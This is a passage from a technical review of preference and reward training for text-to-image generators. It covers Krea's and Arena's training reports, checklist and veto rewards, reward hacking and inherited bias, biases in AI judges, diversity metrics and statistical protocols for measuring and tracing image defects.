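Developers also use LAION-Aesthetics to help select the training data for some base models. If Krea is right, such a base model would already have the "AI look", so comparing it with the tuned generator would not show where the look came from.

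Krea's other explanation is that large and varied preference data help with lettering, anatomy and matching the prompt, where there is a correct answer, but that pooling different people's aesthetic preferences is close to harmful. *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025) lists simple symmetrical compositions, softened textures and uniform colour grading as the results Krea attributes to pooling.

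Under the Bradley–Terry model, pooling raters' choices could produce a bland compromise. Suppose half the raters love grainy street photographs and the other half love flat pastel drawings. Everyone gives their favourite style a score of 2, the other style −2, and a bland picture 0.5. Raters who love photographs choose the photograph over the bland picture 82% of the time, and the other raters choose it 8% of the time, an average of 45%. The bland picture therefore wins 55% of comparisons against either style, although it is nobody's favourite. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices scores it 0.21 points higher than the other two. If the base model makes all three equally often, training on this reward with a KL penalty weight of 0.1 raises the bland picture's share to 81%.

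The result depends on how much people dislike the other style. If everyone scored the bland picture at 0, all three pictures would tie. If one group is larger and nobody objects strongly to anything, the majority's style wins instead. So pooling can cause blandness, but measurements would be needed to tell whether it did so in the public preference datasets. In its summary, LoraAI reports only that training on those datasets led to "some unexpected behaviors".

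Krea's solution was to choose an artistic direction and collect its own preference labels from annotators who knew the generator's weaknesses. It found that fewer than a million samples were enough. This replaces the average taste of many raters with the taste of a few. From Krea's point of view, their preferences aren't an inherited bias, because Krea selected them on purpose, but a user with different tastes will still get pictures that suit Krea's annotators.

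Black Forest Labs, in *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]*, calls oversaturated textures "a known issue in text-to-image generation". The company, which supplied the base model, reports that FLUX.1 Krea matches its commercial generator FLUX1.1 [pro] in human preference tests, but gives no figures. FLUX.1 Krea also did best of its family in Guo and colleagues' test of requests for ugly images, though this may be because its base model was less heavily tuned rather than because of Krea's preference labels.

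### Faults that appeared while Krea trained its next generator

*Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues, June 2026) describes how Krea trained an image generator from scratch. Krea first trained the model, Krea 2, on a very large collection of captioned pictures, then fine-tuned it on a small hand-picked set, trained it on preference pairs, and finally used reinforcement learning with four rewards.

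From the start, the researchers used aesthetic scorers only to discard extremely poor pictures, never to show the generator more of the high-scoring ones. They did this because, they argue, such scorers can penalize blur that a photographer intended. They also removed AI-generated pictures from the initial training data because they had found that even a small proportion biased the generator's output.

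Lee and colleagues say that oversaturated colour and texture problems were common in early versions of the generator, and that fine-tuning on the hand-picked pictures helped to correct them. Those versions had not yet been trained on preference pairs or reward scores, so oversaturation in a finished generator doesn't have to come from its reward.

A different problem arose when Krea trained its generator on preference pairs. With several mixtures of data, both the chosen and the rejected picture became less likely, which the DPO loss allows as long as the rejected picture's likelihood falls more. Lee and colleagues point out that this would be desirable if both pictures were worse than what the generator already made, but that they aren't always worse. As training continued, the generator moved away from what it had originally learned, and fine-grained noise appeared in its pictures.

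This supports the concern that Han and colleagues raised with their toy experiment, and it comes from a large commercial run. However, Krea only described the effect and published no curves of the two probabilities and no count of noisy pictures. To limit the drift, Krea's researchers made sure that most of their synthetic pairs included at least one picture from the current generator. They also developed a variant of DPO, called STPO, which changes the loss and adds a second term, but they don't give its formula or compare its results with those of ordinary DPO.

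### Defects that general AI judges missed

Lee and colleagues found reward hacking in the reinforcement-learning stage. When they optimised only for aesthetics and prompt match, the generator could learn to make pictures that look plausible at first glance but contain extra fingers, malformed limbs or distorted lettering. They report that people notice these defects immediately, but general vision-language models used as judges often miss them.

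They don't explain why the judges miss them. One likely reason is that a judge asked to assess the whole picture can overlook a small defect in an otherwise convincing scene. Asking directly about defects works better, as Hong and colleagues showed with their artefact detector.

Krea trained a separate reward model to detect structural errors and added it to the rewards for aesthetics, prompt match and lettering. Lee and colleagues don't report how accurate this detector is or how many malformed hands the generator drew with and without it. They also don't report how often the generator drew extra fingers before reinforcement learning, so the rewards may have failed to remove existing defects rather than caused them.

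The choice of training prompts also mattered. Lee and colleagues tracked the scores of each prompt's pictures and used a prompt less, or dropped it, when it was too easy, too hard or produced nearly equal scores. They present this as a way to save computing time. It may also reduce the effect of scoring errors, which GRPO magnifies when a prompt's pictures get nearly equal scores.

### A single style from the prompt expander

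In many image services, a language model rewrites the user's prompt as a longer description before passing it to the generator, because generators are trained on detailed captions and produce better pictures from similar text. Krea, which calls its language model a prompt expander, first trained it on pairs of short and long captions, then used reinforcement learning to improve the pictures generated from its descriptions. Some rewards scored the finished pictures, while others depended on whether the description stayed faithful to the original prompt.

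Training the expander can produce a house style even when the image generator doesn't change. If the reward model scores warm evening light highly, the expander can learn to add it to every description, and the generator will draw it. Lee and colleagues say that expanders can settle on one safe, high-scoring style in this way, especially when the rewards for pictures outweigh the other rewards.

To prevent this, the researchers added a reward for variety. A network called DINOv3 converts each picture into a vector, and the reward rises as the pictures made for the same prompt become less alike. The researchers tried gradually reducing the reward's weight, but once it became too small, the expander quickly collapsed towards "less varied generations", so they kept the reward active throughout training. This fits the mathematical argument that maximising a score reduces variety unless another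 term prevents it. The researchers don't report how low the weight was when the collapse began.

A prompt expander also makes it harder to find the cause of a fault. If a company tunes both its generator and its expander, testers who compare pictures from before and after the tuning can't tell which of the two introduced a bias. They can separate the two by giving the old and new generators the same expanded prompts.

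### Training on five million votes

The most detailed account of a large training run is *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, which Ban, Hsu and colleagues at Arena Intelligence published in October 2026. Their reward model uses a vision-language model with 27 billion parameters and learned from about 5 million votes that leaderboard users cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from more than 100 generators. During its training, they randomly changed the pictures' brightness, contrast and saturation by at most 5%, which is too little to hide strong oversaturation.

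The researchers tuned two strong open generators, FLUX.2 [dev] and Ideogram 4, by reinforcement learning. Using 1,000 prompts from leaderboard users, they had an AI judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare a picture from each tuned generator with one from its base model. The judge compared each pair twice, with the order swapped. A win rate of 50% means the tuned generator did no better overall than its base model. The same language model expanded the prompts for the tuned and base models, so the expander can't explain the difference between them.

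With the Arena reward alone, FLUX.2 reached a win rate of only 50.7%. Ideogram 4 reached 26.6%, even though its training included an extra reward for correct lettering. These are the best results from five checkpoints. During the FLUX.2 run, the reward score kept rising, while the judge's overall verdict soon levelled off and then fell. The judge rated the pictures at least as attractive as the base model's but increasingly worse at following the prompt. Ban and colleagues explain that when a single score covers overall quality, a gain in appeal can make up for a missing object.

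The table gives win rates for different combinations of rewards. Every combination except the one in the second row uses the Arena reward model. A second AI judge, GPT-5.4, compared the same pictures.

| Rewards used in training | FLUX.2, Gemini | FLUX.2, GPT-5.4 | Ideogram 4, Gemini | Ideogram 4, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% | 26.6% | 28.5% |
| requested content only | 36.6% | 36.7% | – | – |
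| preference and requested content | 58.9% | 55.7% | 40.1% | 57.9% |
| the same, with a penalty for unrequested content | 64.2% | 56.1% | 55.3% | 62.3% |
| the same, with a veto on known faults | 63.5% | 56.7% | – | – |
| average of the two generators above | 66.0% | 57.2% | – | – |

The judges sometimes disagree about whether training helped. Gemini preferred the base Ideogram 4 to the version trained on preference and requested content, while GPT-5.4 preferred the trained version. Both found that preference-only training made Ideogram 4 much worse, and neither found a clear improvement in FLUX.2 trained on the Arena reward alone.

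These results look like reward hacking, but no people judged the preference-only generators. The Arena reward model predicts how leaderboard users will vote. If those users tend to choose the more attractive picture even when an object is missing, the reward model may have learned their preference correctly, and the generator would have inherited their bias. Ban and colleagues could have distinguished the two explanations by entering a preference-only generator on the leaderboard, but they entered only generators trained on combined rewards.

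Combining more preference scorers did not remove the need to check the images' content. The researchers also followed a published recipe that trains on PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP together and adds tests of objects and lettering in some stages. The resulting FLUX.2 model won only 29.0% of comparisons with Gemini as the judge and 39.6% with GPT-5.4.

### Checking a picture against a list

The other rewards come from checklists. Before training, a language model turned each of the 10,000 training prompts into about 18 yes-or-no questions. During training, a vision-language model answered these questions for each picture, and the reward was the share of "yes" answers.

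Some questions depend on others. One prompt asks for a colouring-book page with a mandala made of moons, tiny skulls, cassettes and keys. Its checklist has 16 questions, including whether there are skulls, whether they are tiny and whether they are part of the mandala. If the picture has no skulls, all three count as "no" and it loses 3/16 of the reward.

A generator can exploit this checklist too. Given a prompt for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, the generator trained on both preference and requested content also placed a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues suggest that training encouraged extra objects because they make the requested ideas easier to recognise. Nothing in the checklist lowered the score for unrequested objects.

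They therefore wrote a second checklist that penalises unwanted additions, but applying it to every prompt removed harmless details and turned one background plain white. To avoid this, they had a language model label prompts as strict, neutral or open, and used the penalty only for strict ones, such as a request for a spaceship "with no background". Gemini's win rate for FLUX.2 rose from 60.5% with the penalty on every prompt to 64.2% with it on strict prompts only.

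Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts themselves and agreed with the language model 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict. They agreed on 100 of the 120 prompts it had labelled strict, so about one in six of those would have received the penalty when it wasn't appropriate. The researchers did not have people check the questions about requested content.

### A veto on known faults

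The combined rewards left some faults in place. Ban and colleagues examined 205 cases in which their best version of FLUX.2 had failed and found two recurring problems. The model added unrequested, garbled lettering, such as strings of letters on a napkin, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt requested another style. When a prompt named the Swedish children's illustrator Elsa Beskow, the base model imitated a storybook drawing, while the tuned model made something closer to a photograph. The researchers don't say how many of the 205 failures were of each type.

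They built a detector for each problem. One uses a vision-language model to check whether the picture is free of garbled or needlessly repeated text. The other uses the same vision-language model to judge whether a picture from the tuned generator is more photorealistic than one from the base model. They use this second detector only when the prompt specifies a style other than photography. The comparison helps because it is hard to judge from a single picture how much realism is too much. But it can't correct a base model that was already too photorealistic.

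A detected fault cancels any benefit the picture would get from a high preference score. Let z be the preference score in standard deviations above the average for the batch, and let v be 1 if a detector finds a fault and 0 otherwise. The score used in training is:

adjusted preference = z − v × max(z, 0)

Suppose a picture scores 1.5 for preference and 0.5 for requested content, measured the same way. Its total is 2.0 if it has no detected fault. A detected fault cancels the preference score, leaving a total of 0.5. If a faulty picture has a preference score of −0.8, that score stays the same because there is no benefit to cancel.

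Under the veto, a picture gains no points for being clean. If the detectors' results were instead added as another reward, a generator could raise its total by making dull pictures that never trigger a detector. The veto still favours clean pictures indirectly, because training compares each picture's total with the average for the same prompt. If two pictures both have a preference score of 1.5 and the veto reduces one to zero, the clean picture is above their average and the faulty one is below it.

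| How the detectors enter training | Arena reward, Gemini | Arena reward, GPT-5.4 | PickScore, Gemini | PickScore, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| as an extra reward | 52.6% | 47.3% | 41.9% | 41.1% |
| as a veto | 63.5% | 56.7% | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| no detectors | 64.2% | 56.1% | 58.1% | 61.1% |

The veto was clearly better than the extra reward, but it didn't improve on training without detectors. It did change the kinds of comparisons the generator won. Clean lettering accounted for 9% of wins with the veto and 3% without it, which suggests that the detector for garbled text had some effect. The most direct test would be to compare how often garbled lettering or photorealistic drift occurred before and after the researchers added the veto, but they don't report those rates.

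The gain came from averaging the weights of the generator trained with the veto and the one trained without it. The averaged generator reached 66.0% with the Arena reward and 62.6% with PickScore, according to Gemini. On 791 prompts not used to choose the checkpoints, it reached 60.1%, while both original generators scored 56.3%. Averaging two checkpoints from the veto run alone gave smaller gains or none, so combining the two training methods seems to have helped. But Ban and colleagues ran each experiment with only one random seed, and repeated runs could differ by a few points.

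A veto can only block faults that someone has already found. Neither detector checks for oversaturation or unusually attractive faces. The researchers looked for recurring faults in comparisons the generator had lost, so they could easily have missed faults that help it win.

### The effect of more preference data

Ban and colleagues tested whether more votes helped by training FLUX.2 on earlier versions of the reward model, using the same checklists each time.

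| Votes seen by the reward model | Win rate against the base model |
|---|---|
| about 10,000 | 53.7% |
| about 100,000 | 60.7% |
| about 500,000 | 61.1% |
| about 5.6 million | 64.2% |

They conclude that more preference data consistently improves the generator. But the first three versions of the reward model are checkpoints from a single training run that processed about 1,000 votes at a time, so the version trained on 10,000 votes had been updated only about ten times. Training for longer on the same 10,000 votes might have produced a considerably better reward model, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. The difference between 100,000 and 500,000 votes is also much smaller than the margin of error, about 2.5 points for each win rate.

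The comparison with PickScore raises further doubt about the benefit of more votes, because the result depends on the judge. PickScore is older and much smaller than the Arena reward model, and it learned from about a tenth as many comparisons. With Gemini as the judge, the final version of FLUX.2 trained with the Arena reward had a win rate of 66.0%, against 62.6% for the PickScore version. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the PickScore version did better, at 62.3% against 57.2%. The researchers had also used Gemini to choose the checkpoints.

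### The test on the live leaderboard

Ban and colleagues entered their generators on the Arena leaderboard, where users compare two pictures without knowing which generators made them. The tuned FLUX.2 scored 1,202 Elo points and its base model scored 1,133. This 69-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 60%. If the reported margins of error of 13 and 14 points are independent, the lead is probably between 50 and 88 points, or a win rate of 57% to 62%.

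The gain is therefore real for these voters, and it lies between the two AI judges' estimates of 66% and 57%. It doesn't show that the veto helped, because the version of FLUX.2 trained without the veto or the averaging scored 1,190, which differs from the other tuned version's score by only 12 points, within the margin of error. Ideogram 4 started from a higher score, and training added about 20 points, equivalent to an expected win rate of 53%. That placed it above every other open generator on the leaderboard at the time.

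Live votes are a good safeguard against reward hacking but a poor one against inherited bias. If the reward model had overrated some kind of picture that voters dislike, the tuned generator would probably have lost votes for making it. But the reward model was trained on votes from the same leaderboard, which the researchers' own company runs, and the training prompts came from its users, so any bias those voters share would raise both the reward and the final score. An attractive face, for example, could help a picture at both stages. Mannering and colleagues' simulation suggests that such a preference can add many Elo points when the comparisons consist of portraits.

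Voters also often choose between pictures from two generators that have both had preference training. If both pictures are oversaturated, developers learn almost nothing from the vote about whether the user would have preferred natural colour. Even millions of such votes can provide little evidence that a reward model's scores for saturation are wrong.

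## How residual errors are detected and measured

A tester can look for residual errors by comparing the tuned generator's pictures with the base model's. The comparison can use other reward models, human raters, AI judges, measures of variety or a direct count of one fault. Each method misses different errors.

### Held-out scorers

The usual test for over-optimisation comes from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, who tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on one reward and scored its pictures with another that was held out of training. They plotted the held-out score against the training reward rather than training time, because slow methods would otherwise have looked safer just for having optimised less. They take it as a sign of over-optimisation if the held-out score falls, or rises only slowly, as the training reward climbs. They set no threshold for "slowly", so the test can rank training methods but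 can't show that a particular generator is free of over-optimisation.

The result depends heavily on the choice of second scorer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used ImageReward to check training on LAION-Aesthetics, PickScore to check training on HPSv2, and HPSv2 to check training on PickScore. But HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned from the same type of CLIP image encoder, as *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) notes. If the encoder loses a small detail such as a sixth finger, both scorers will probably miss it. Shared training data can cause the same problem. HPSv3, for example, was trained partly on Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore.

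Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* how related scorers can mislead. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore, HPSv2.1, or the verdicts of an AI judge that compared pictures in pairs. The table shows how often each scorer rated the tuned generator's picture above the base model's when both started from the same prompt and noise.

| Training reward | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward | VQAScore |
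|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 65.9% | 79.3% | 59.6% | 49.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 80.2% | 63.1% | 59.1% | 48.6% |
| AI judge | 62.4% | 57.8% | 61.9% | 52.6% |

PickScore measured a larger improvement in the generator trained on HPSv2.1 than in the one trained on the AI judge. HPSv2.1 likewise scored the PickScore generator above the AI judge's. But when people compared the pictures, they chose those from the AI judge's generator 58.1% of the time against the HPSv2.1 generator and 56.5% against the PickScore generator. ImageReward, which uses a different encoder, and VQAScore, which measures only prompt match, both ranked the three generators consistently with the human choices. This is a single experiment, but it supports choosing a held-out scorer with a different encoder and different training data.

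A generator tuned on one scorer needs to be tested with a second, even when the test prompts are new. Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, tuned a fast generator on ImageReward and tested it on prompts from a different collection, where its average ImageReward score rose from 0.78 to 1.00. The gain carried over to new prompts, but any error in ImageReward would carry over too, so the higher score doesn't show that the pictures improved. The researchers also used a second measure, FID, which compares a set of pictures with a reference set, to choose among checkpoints.

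A scorer unrelated to the one used in training can still be insensitive to some faults. Hong and colleagues found that several common scorers could barely distinguish clean pictures from defective ones, so a steady score from a held-out scorer is not evidence that a generator draws hands correctly.

### Human comparisons

In a blind comparison, raters see two pictures for one prompt in random order and don't know which generator made which. Chang and colleagues collected 1,500 judgements this way, from five raters on 300 prompts, and reported overall preference and prompt match separately. Raters preferred the AI judge's generator to its base model 62.0% of the time overall and 58.3% of the time for prompt match. Against the HPSv2.1 generator, its lead was slightly larger for prompt match (59.7%) than overall (58.1%), a difference that a single question would not have shown.

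The 95% interval around the 62.0% runs from 58.2% to 65.8%, or 3.8 points either side. This is wider than the 2.5 points or so that 1,500 independent judgements would give, because repeated judgements of the same prompt are not independent. The 1,500 judgements therefore carry about as much information as 630 independent ones, and adding prompts would usually narrow the interval more than adding raters.

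An overall vote can also hide a rise in the defect rate. Suppose raters prefer the tuned generator's picture to the base model's 70% of the time when the tuned picture is clean and 30% of the time when it has a visible defect. If 5% of the tuned generator's pictures are defective, it wins 68% of comparisons. If training triples the defect rate to 15%, it still wins 64%, so a developer who looks only at the vote will still judge the generator successful.

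Some faults barely affect overall preference votes. Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026), in *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, had more than 40 AI researchers rate pairs of pictures overall and on six attributes: aesthetics, artefacts, anatomy, composition, style and the presence of the requested objects. The overall rating correlated strongly with every attribute except the presence of objects, so a generator could leave out requested objects without losing many votes. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* accordingly states that its reward model, which was trained on overall votes, does not explicitly monitor prompt adherence.

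### How AI judges differ from people

Parthasarathy and colleagues gave the same pairs to several AI judges. GPT-4o's overall ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.46, and PickScore's at 0.50. The team describes this as good alignment, but people agreed with one another much more closely. When college students rated a subset of the pairs, their ratings correlated with the AI researchers' at 0.75 to 0.88, depending on the attribute.

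The AI judges also weighed the attributes differently from people. They agreed with people most about whether the requested objects were present, the attribute that mattered least to people's overall ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings followed that attribute closely, while people's depended more on style and artefacts. An AI judge can therefore prefer the same picture as a person for a different reason, and the two may disagree once training changes the pictures.

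To test single attributes, the researchers built sets of pictures with known answers. For anatomy, they rendered a 3D model of the human body, bending its joints in impossible ways in half of the pictures.

| Test | Human evaluator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best model fine-tuned for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative position of two objects | 99% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 91.2% |
| Style | 79% | 61.8% | 60.4% | 81.8% |
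| Anatomy | 78.2% | 51.6% | 52.0% | 57.6% |

Guessing would give about 50% on the anatomy test. The AI judges often called running or kicking bodies impossible, so they may have been reacting to unusual poses. The rendered bodies don't have extra fingers or melted faces, so the test doesn't measure how well the judges detect those errors. The judges date from 2024.

In *SalArt-VQA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 20 newer models whether each picture in a set contained a clearly visible defect. The set had 475 generated pictures with one obvious defect each, such as an extra finger, and 356 real photographs of similar scenes.

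| Judge | Defective pictures flagged | Real photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 49.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.3% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4% | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 0% |
| Human raters | 100% | 0.5% |

The human score is so high partly because annotators had selected pictures with obvious defects. The test may also overstate some models' ability to detect defects, because every defective picture was generated and every clean one was a photograph, so a model could do well just by recognising generated pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered every follow-up question about where the defect was and what was wrong for only 54% of the defective pictures.

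*ArtifactLens* (2026) suggests that such models miss defects because the defects are small, and because the models were trained on few examples of them and tend to neglect rare categories. It recommends asking about arms, hands and faces separately, and reports that a few hundred labelled pictures are enough to make an existing model a good detector.

### The order of the pictures

The order in which pictures are shown also biases AI judges. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the judge Qwen3-VL-8B chose the first picture in 62.5% of pairs. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) gave a Qwen judge several pictures at a time for each of 300 prompts. The judge chose the first one in 45% of calls, compared with 28% expected from an unbiased judge, and it changed its choice on 54% of prompts when the order changed. Replacing the labels A, B, C and D with arbitrary codes didn't remove the bias.

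If a judge favours whichever picture comes first, always showing the tuned generator's picture first will make the generator look improved. Asking about each pair in both orders prevents this. Suppose the judge prefers picture A by 0.4 on a log-odds scale and adds 0.8 for whichever picture comes first. It favours A by 1.2 when A is first and B by 0.4 when A is second. Counting each answer as one vote gives a tie, but adding A's scores, 1.2 and −0.4, cancels the position bonus and leaves A ahead by 0.8.

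When a judge sees more than two pictures at once, its choice among the better ones can also depend on a worse one. Chang and colleagues took sets of three pictures and added a fourth that the judge itself considered worse than the leading two, trying up to 50 such pictures per set. For all five judges they tested, in 34% to 46% of sets, the winner among the original three depended on which bad picture they added. Adding near-identical copies of a single bad picture changed the winner in only 9% to 18% of sets, so random variation explains only part of the effect. When the judges compared two pictures at a time, the effect nearly disappeared.

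These precautions remove errors caused by presentation. A judge that likes vivid colour will still favour the more saturated picture in either order.

### Why variety needs its own measure

A reward model scores one picture at a time, so an average score can't show whether the pictures resemble one another. Fifty copies of one excellent picture have the same average as fifty different pictures of equal quality. In an example from Jena and colleagues, Stable Diffusion XL tuned on PickScore drew high-scoring pictures of an astronaut on a rainbow unicorn, but the poses and backgrounds no longer varied.

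The Vendi Score measures variety within a set of pictures. A network first turns each of the n pictures into a vector, called an embedding. The tester puts the cosine similarity of every two embeddings into a table, divides the table by n, and finds its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1. The score is:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score can be read as the effective number of different pictures in a set. Eight identical pictures score 1, and eight with no similarity to one another score 8. Four copies each of two unrelated pictures score 2. Pictures for the same prompt usually have fairly similar embeddings, so real scores tend to be much lower than the number of pictures. If every pair among eight pictures had a similarity of 0.8, the score would be 2.2.

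The tester should compute the diversity score separately for each prompt and then average the results. Pooling pictures of cats, castles and ships would give a high score even if the generator produced the same picture every time for each subject.

*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) compared the Vendi Score with people's judgements of which of two image sets was more varied. The score agreed with them about 65% of the time, and about 80% when the sets clearly differed. The accuracy of the human judgements depended on the instructions. In a pilot with known answers, raters comparing sets of eight images were right only 27% of the time when asked about variety in general. Accuracy rose to 53% when the question named an attribute, such as the material of a chair, and to 78% when raters first counted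 the different kinds.

A general embedding may miss the kind of variety a tester cares about. For example, a set of portraits could vary in background while every face has the same skin tone. *T-DIG* (2026) addresses this by computing the Vendi Score from a similarity measure that takes the name of an attribute, such as pose or lighting, as input.

Some researchers instead compare the tuned generator's pictures with the base model's. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) does this with FID, using the base model's pictures as the reference set. But FID also rises when the style changes and variety doesn't, for example if all the pictures become watercolours. Jena and colleagues therefore propose a spectral distance, which compares only how widely the two sets of image embeddings are spread. It isn't affected by a shift in style, but it also can't detect a change from varied street scenes to equally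 varied portraits. Jena and colleagues also report recall, which estimates how much of the base model's range the tuned generator still covers.

None of these measures shows whether the lost variety was worth keeping. A base model that often produces broken images may score high for variety partly because images can be broken in many ways.

### Counting a specific fault

The most direct measure is the share of pictures with the fault. For an artefact, people mark each picture as clean or defective. Average colour saturation can be calculated from the pixels without a learned scorer. Chang and colleagues did this for their longer training runs and found that average saturation was within 1.4% of the base model's.

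Small increases in a rare defect take many pictures to detect. Suppose 5% of the base model's pictures have artefacts and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of pictures needed from each model is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 100 pictures per model, the expected counts would be 5 and 8, a difference that chance could easily produce.

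The formula assumes that pictures are independent, but pictures made for the same prompt tend to share defects. With ten pictures per prompt and a correlation of 0.1 between their defects, the number of pictures required grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 2,000 per model.

Using the same prompts and starting noise for the base and tuned models can reduce the number of images needed to detect a change in how often a defect occurs. Only pairs in which one picture has the defect and the other doesn't are evidence of a change. If the defect appears only in the base model's picture in 2% of pairs and only in the tuned model's in 5%, about 600 pairs are enough. This advantage shrinks as training continues, because the tuned model may come to produce an entirely different picture from the same noise.

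An automatic detector saves labour, but its mistakes make the difference between two models harder to measure. If Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the same error rates on ordinary generated pictures as in Zhang, Sun and colleagues' test, it would flag about 10.6% of the base model's pictures and 12.9% of the tuned generator's. A true increase of 3 points would appear as 2.3, and the tester would need about 3,070 pictures per model to detect it. If training also changed the pictures in a way that affected the detector, such as by smoothing skin, even a large sample could give the wrong answer.

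Testers have to count a fault separately for each group to find out whether it affects some groups more than others. Suppose artefacts appear in 5% of one model's pictures of women and 8% of another's, but in 5% of both models' pictures of men. Showing that the change differs by gender takes about 1,880 pictures of each gender from each model, or some 7,500 in all. People also need to check the labels for race and gender, because classifiers' errors can vary between groups.

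Testers need to know which faults to look for before they can count them. Ban and colleagues looked for faults in comparisons their generator had lost, and testers should also check a random sample of its wins.

### Tracing a fault to its source

Any change to the weights can damage a generator, so a higher defect rate after training doesn't prove that the reward caused the increase. The following protocol helps separate the possible causes.

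1. Before training, define the fault and choose a set of prompts that the training won't use. Fix the random seeds, the guidance scale and any prompt expansion, so that every model gets the same inputs.
2. Train the base model on the suspected reward and save several checkpoints.
3. Train another copy of the base model in the same way on a second reward, preferably one with a different encoder and different raters.
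4. Generate pictures from the base model and every checkpoint, shuffle them, and have people mark the fault without knowing which model made each picture.
5. Compare the fault's rate across checkpoints, and compare the two runs at points where they have moved a similar distance from the base model.

The table shows how a tester might interpret the results for a fault that appears in 5% of the base model's pictures.

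| After training on the suspected reward | After training on the second reward | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | the fault was already in the base model, and training left it alone |
| 12% | 5% | the suspected reward caused the increase |
| 12% | 12% | the two rewards share an error, or the training method causes the fault |
| 5% | 1% | the fault was in the base model, and only the second reward corrects it |

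If a fault becomes more common under both rewards, a third run trained on random scores can help to explain why. If the fault becomes more common in that run too, the training method is probably responsible. A steady rise across checkpoints is better evidence than a single high count, which could come from one unstable stage of training.

Hong and colleagues used much of this design, but they tracked artefacts with an automatic detector. Blind human counts of artefacts in images from the base model and each checkpoint would have shown more clearly whether training added any.

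The protocol can't trace faults already in the base model, such as those introduced when its developers used an aesthetic scorer to filter the training pictures. Finding them would require training a second base model on unfiltered data, which few testers can afford.

If the suspected reward causes the fault, the tester can make matched images with and without the fault, score them with the reward model, and ask people which they prefer. If the reward model scores the faulty image higher but people prefer the clean one, the fault is a case of reward hacking. If people also prefer the faulty image, the fault is probably an inherited bias.

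## Tests of proposed repairs

A repair can help identify the cause of an error. If a developer changes one part of the training and an error disappears, that part was probably involved. But a repair can also hide an error without removing its source. For instance, a strong KL penalty may keep a generator from drawing duplicated limbs while the reward model still scores them highly.

### Optimising less

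The simplest repairs limit how far the generator moves from the base model, either with a KL penalty or by stopping training early. They suit reward hacking, where the score is roughly right for familiar pictures but wrong for unusual ones. In that case, image quality rises and then falls during training, so a developer who stops near the peak keeps most of the gain.

A stronger KL penalty can reduce the improvements a developer wants along with the effects of an inherited bias. Suppose half of the base model's portraits have well-drawn hands and half, independently, have conventionally attractive faces. The reward model adds one point for each, but the developer wants only the better hands. At the KL-penalised optimum with a penalty weight of 0.5, each feature appears in 88% of portraits. Raising the weight to 2 cuts both shares to 62%.

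Early stopping involves the same trade-off if the generator learns both features at the same speed. It also requires a sign of when to stop. With reward hacking, the sign is that people begin to prefer the earlier pictures. This sign is missing when the generator has inherited a bias that the raters share, because they will keep preferring the later pictures.

He et al. object that penalising every picture slows learning and makes the generator less likely to find good pictures that the base model rarely makes. Their method, GARDO, penalises only pictures with high uncertainty. They report less reward hacking and more variety, as measured by scorers not used in training. GARDO addresses errors on unfamiliar pictures, but it would probably leave a consistent bias in place. If people consistently preferred attractive faces, a reward model trained on their choices may give those faces higher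 scores with little uncertainty.

### Using the base model for the early steps

Jena and colleagues point out that the early steps of noise removal decide what kind of picture emerges, while the later ones add fine detail. Their method, annealed importance guidance, starts each picture with the base model and gradually hands over to the tuned generator. At each step t, it mixes the two models' directions for removing noise:

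direction = γ(t) × base model's direction + (1 − γ(t)) × tuned generator's direction

The weight γ falls from 1 at the noisiest step to 0 at the last step. The method needs no further training, so a user can try several schedules for γ on a finished generator. By contrast, Jena and colleagues needed another training run of 32 GPU hours to test a new KL penalty weight.

They also compared it with LoRA scaling, which multiplies the small set of weights added in tuning by a number between 0 and 1. They prove that, under some assumptions, this has the same effect as penalising distance from the base model's weights. It therefore weakens the tuning at every step, including the late ones.

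The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore and on HPSv2, then measured reward and variety at many settings of each method. Annealed guidance gave the best trade-off between the two, though its lead was smaller for the generators tuned on HPSv2. In a user study, 36 people cast more than 1,500 votes on sets of nine pictures, made either with annealed guidance or by the tuned generator alone. They favoured the guided sets for variety and quality, and the guidance didn't worsen the match to the prompt. Participants didn't compare annealed guidance with a KL penalty or with LoRA scaling.

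Using the base model for the early steps restores variety, so the tuned generator's early steps probably caused much of the loss. But the tuned generator still runs the late steps, which can carry its style into the picture. Jena and colleagues noticed that tuning made pictures look cartoonish and dreamy even when the prompt was for a photo, and annealed guidance preserved more of this look than LoRA scaling did. Oversaturated colour could survive in the same way.

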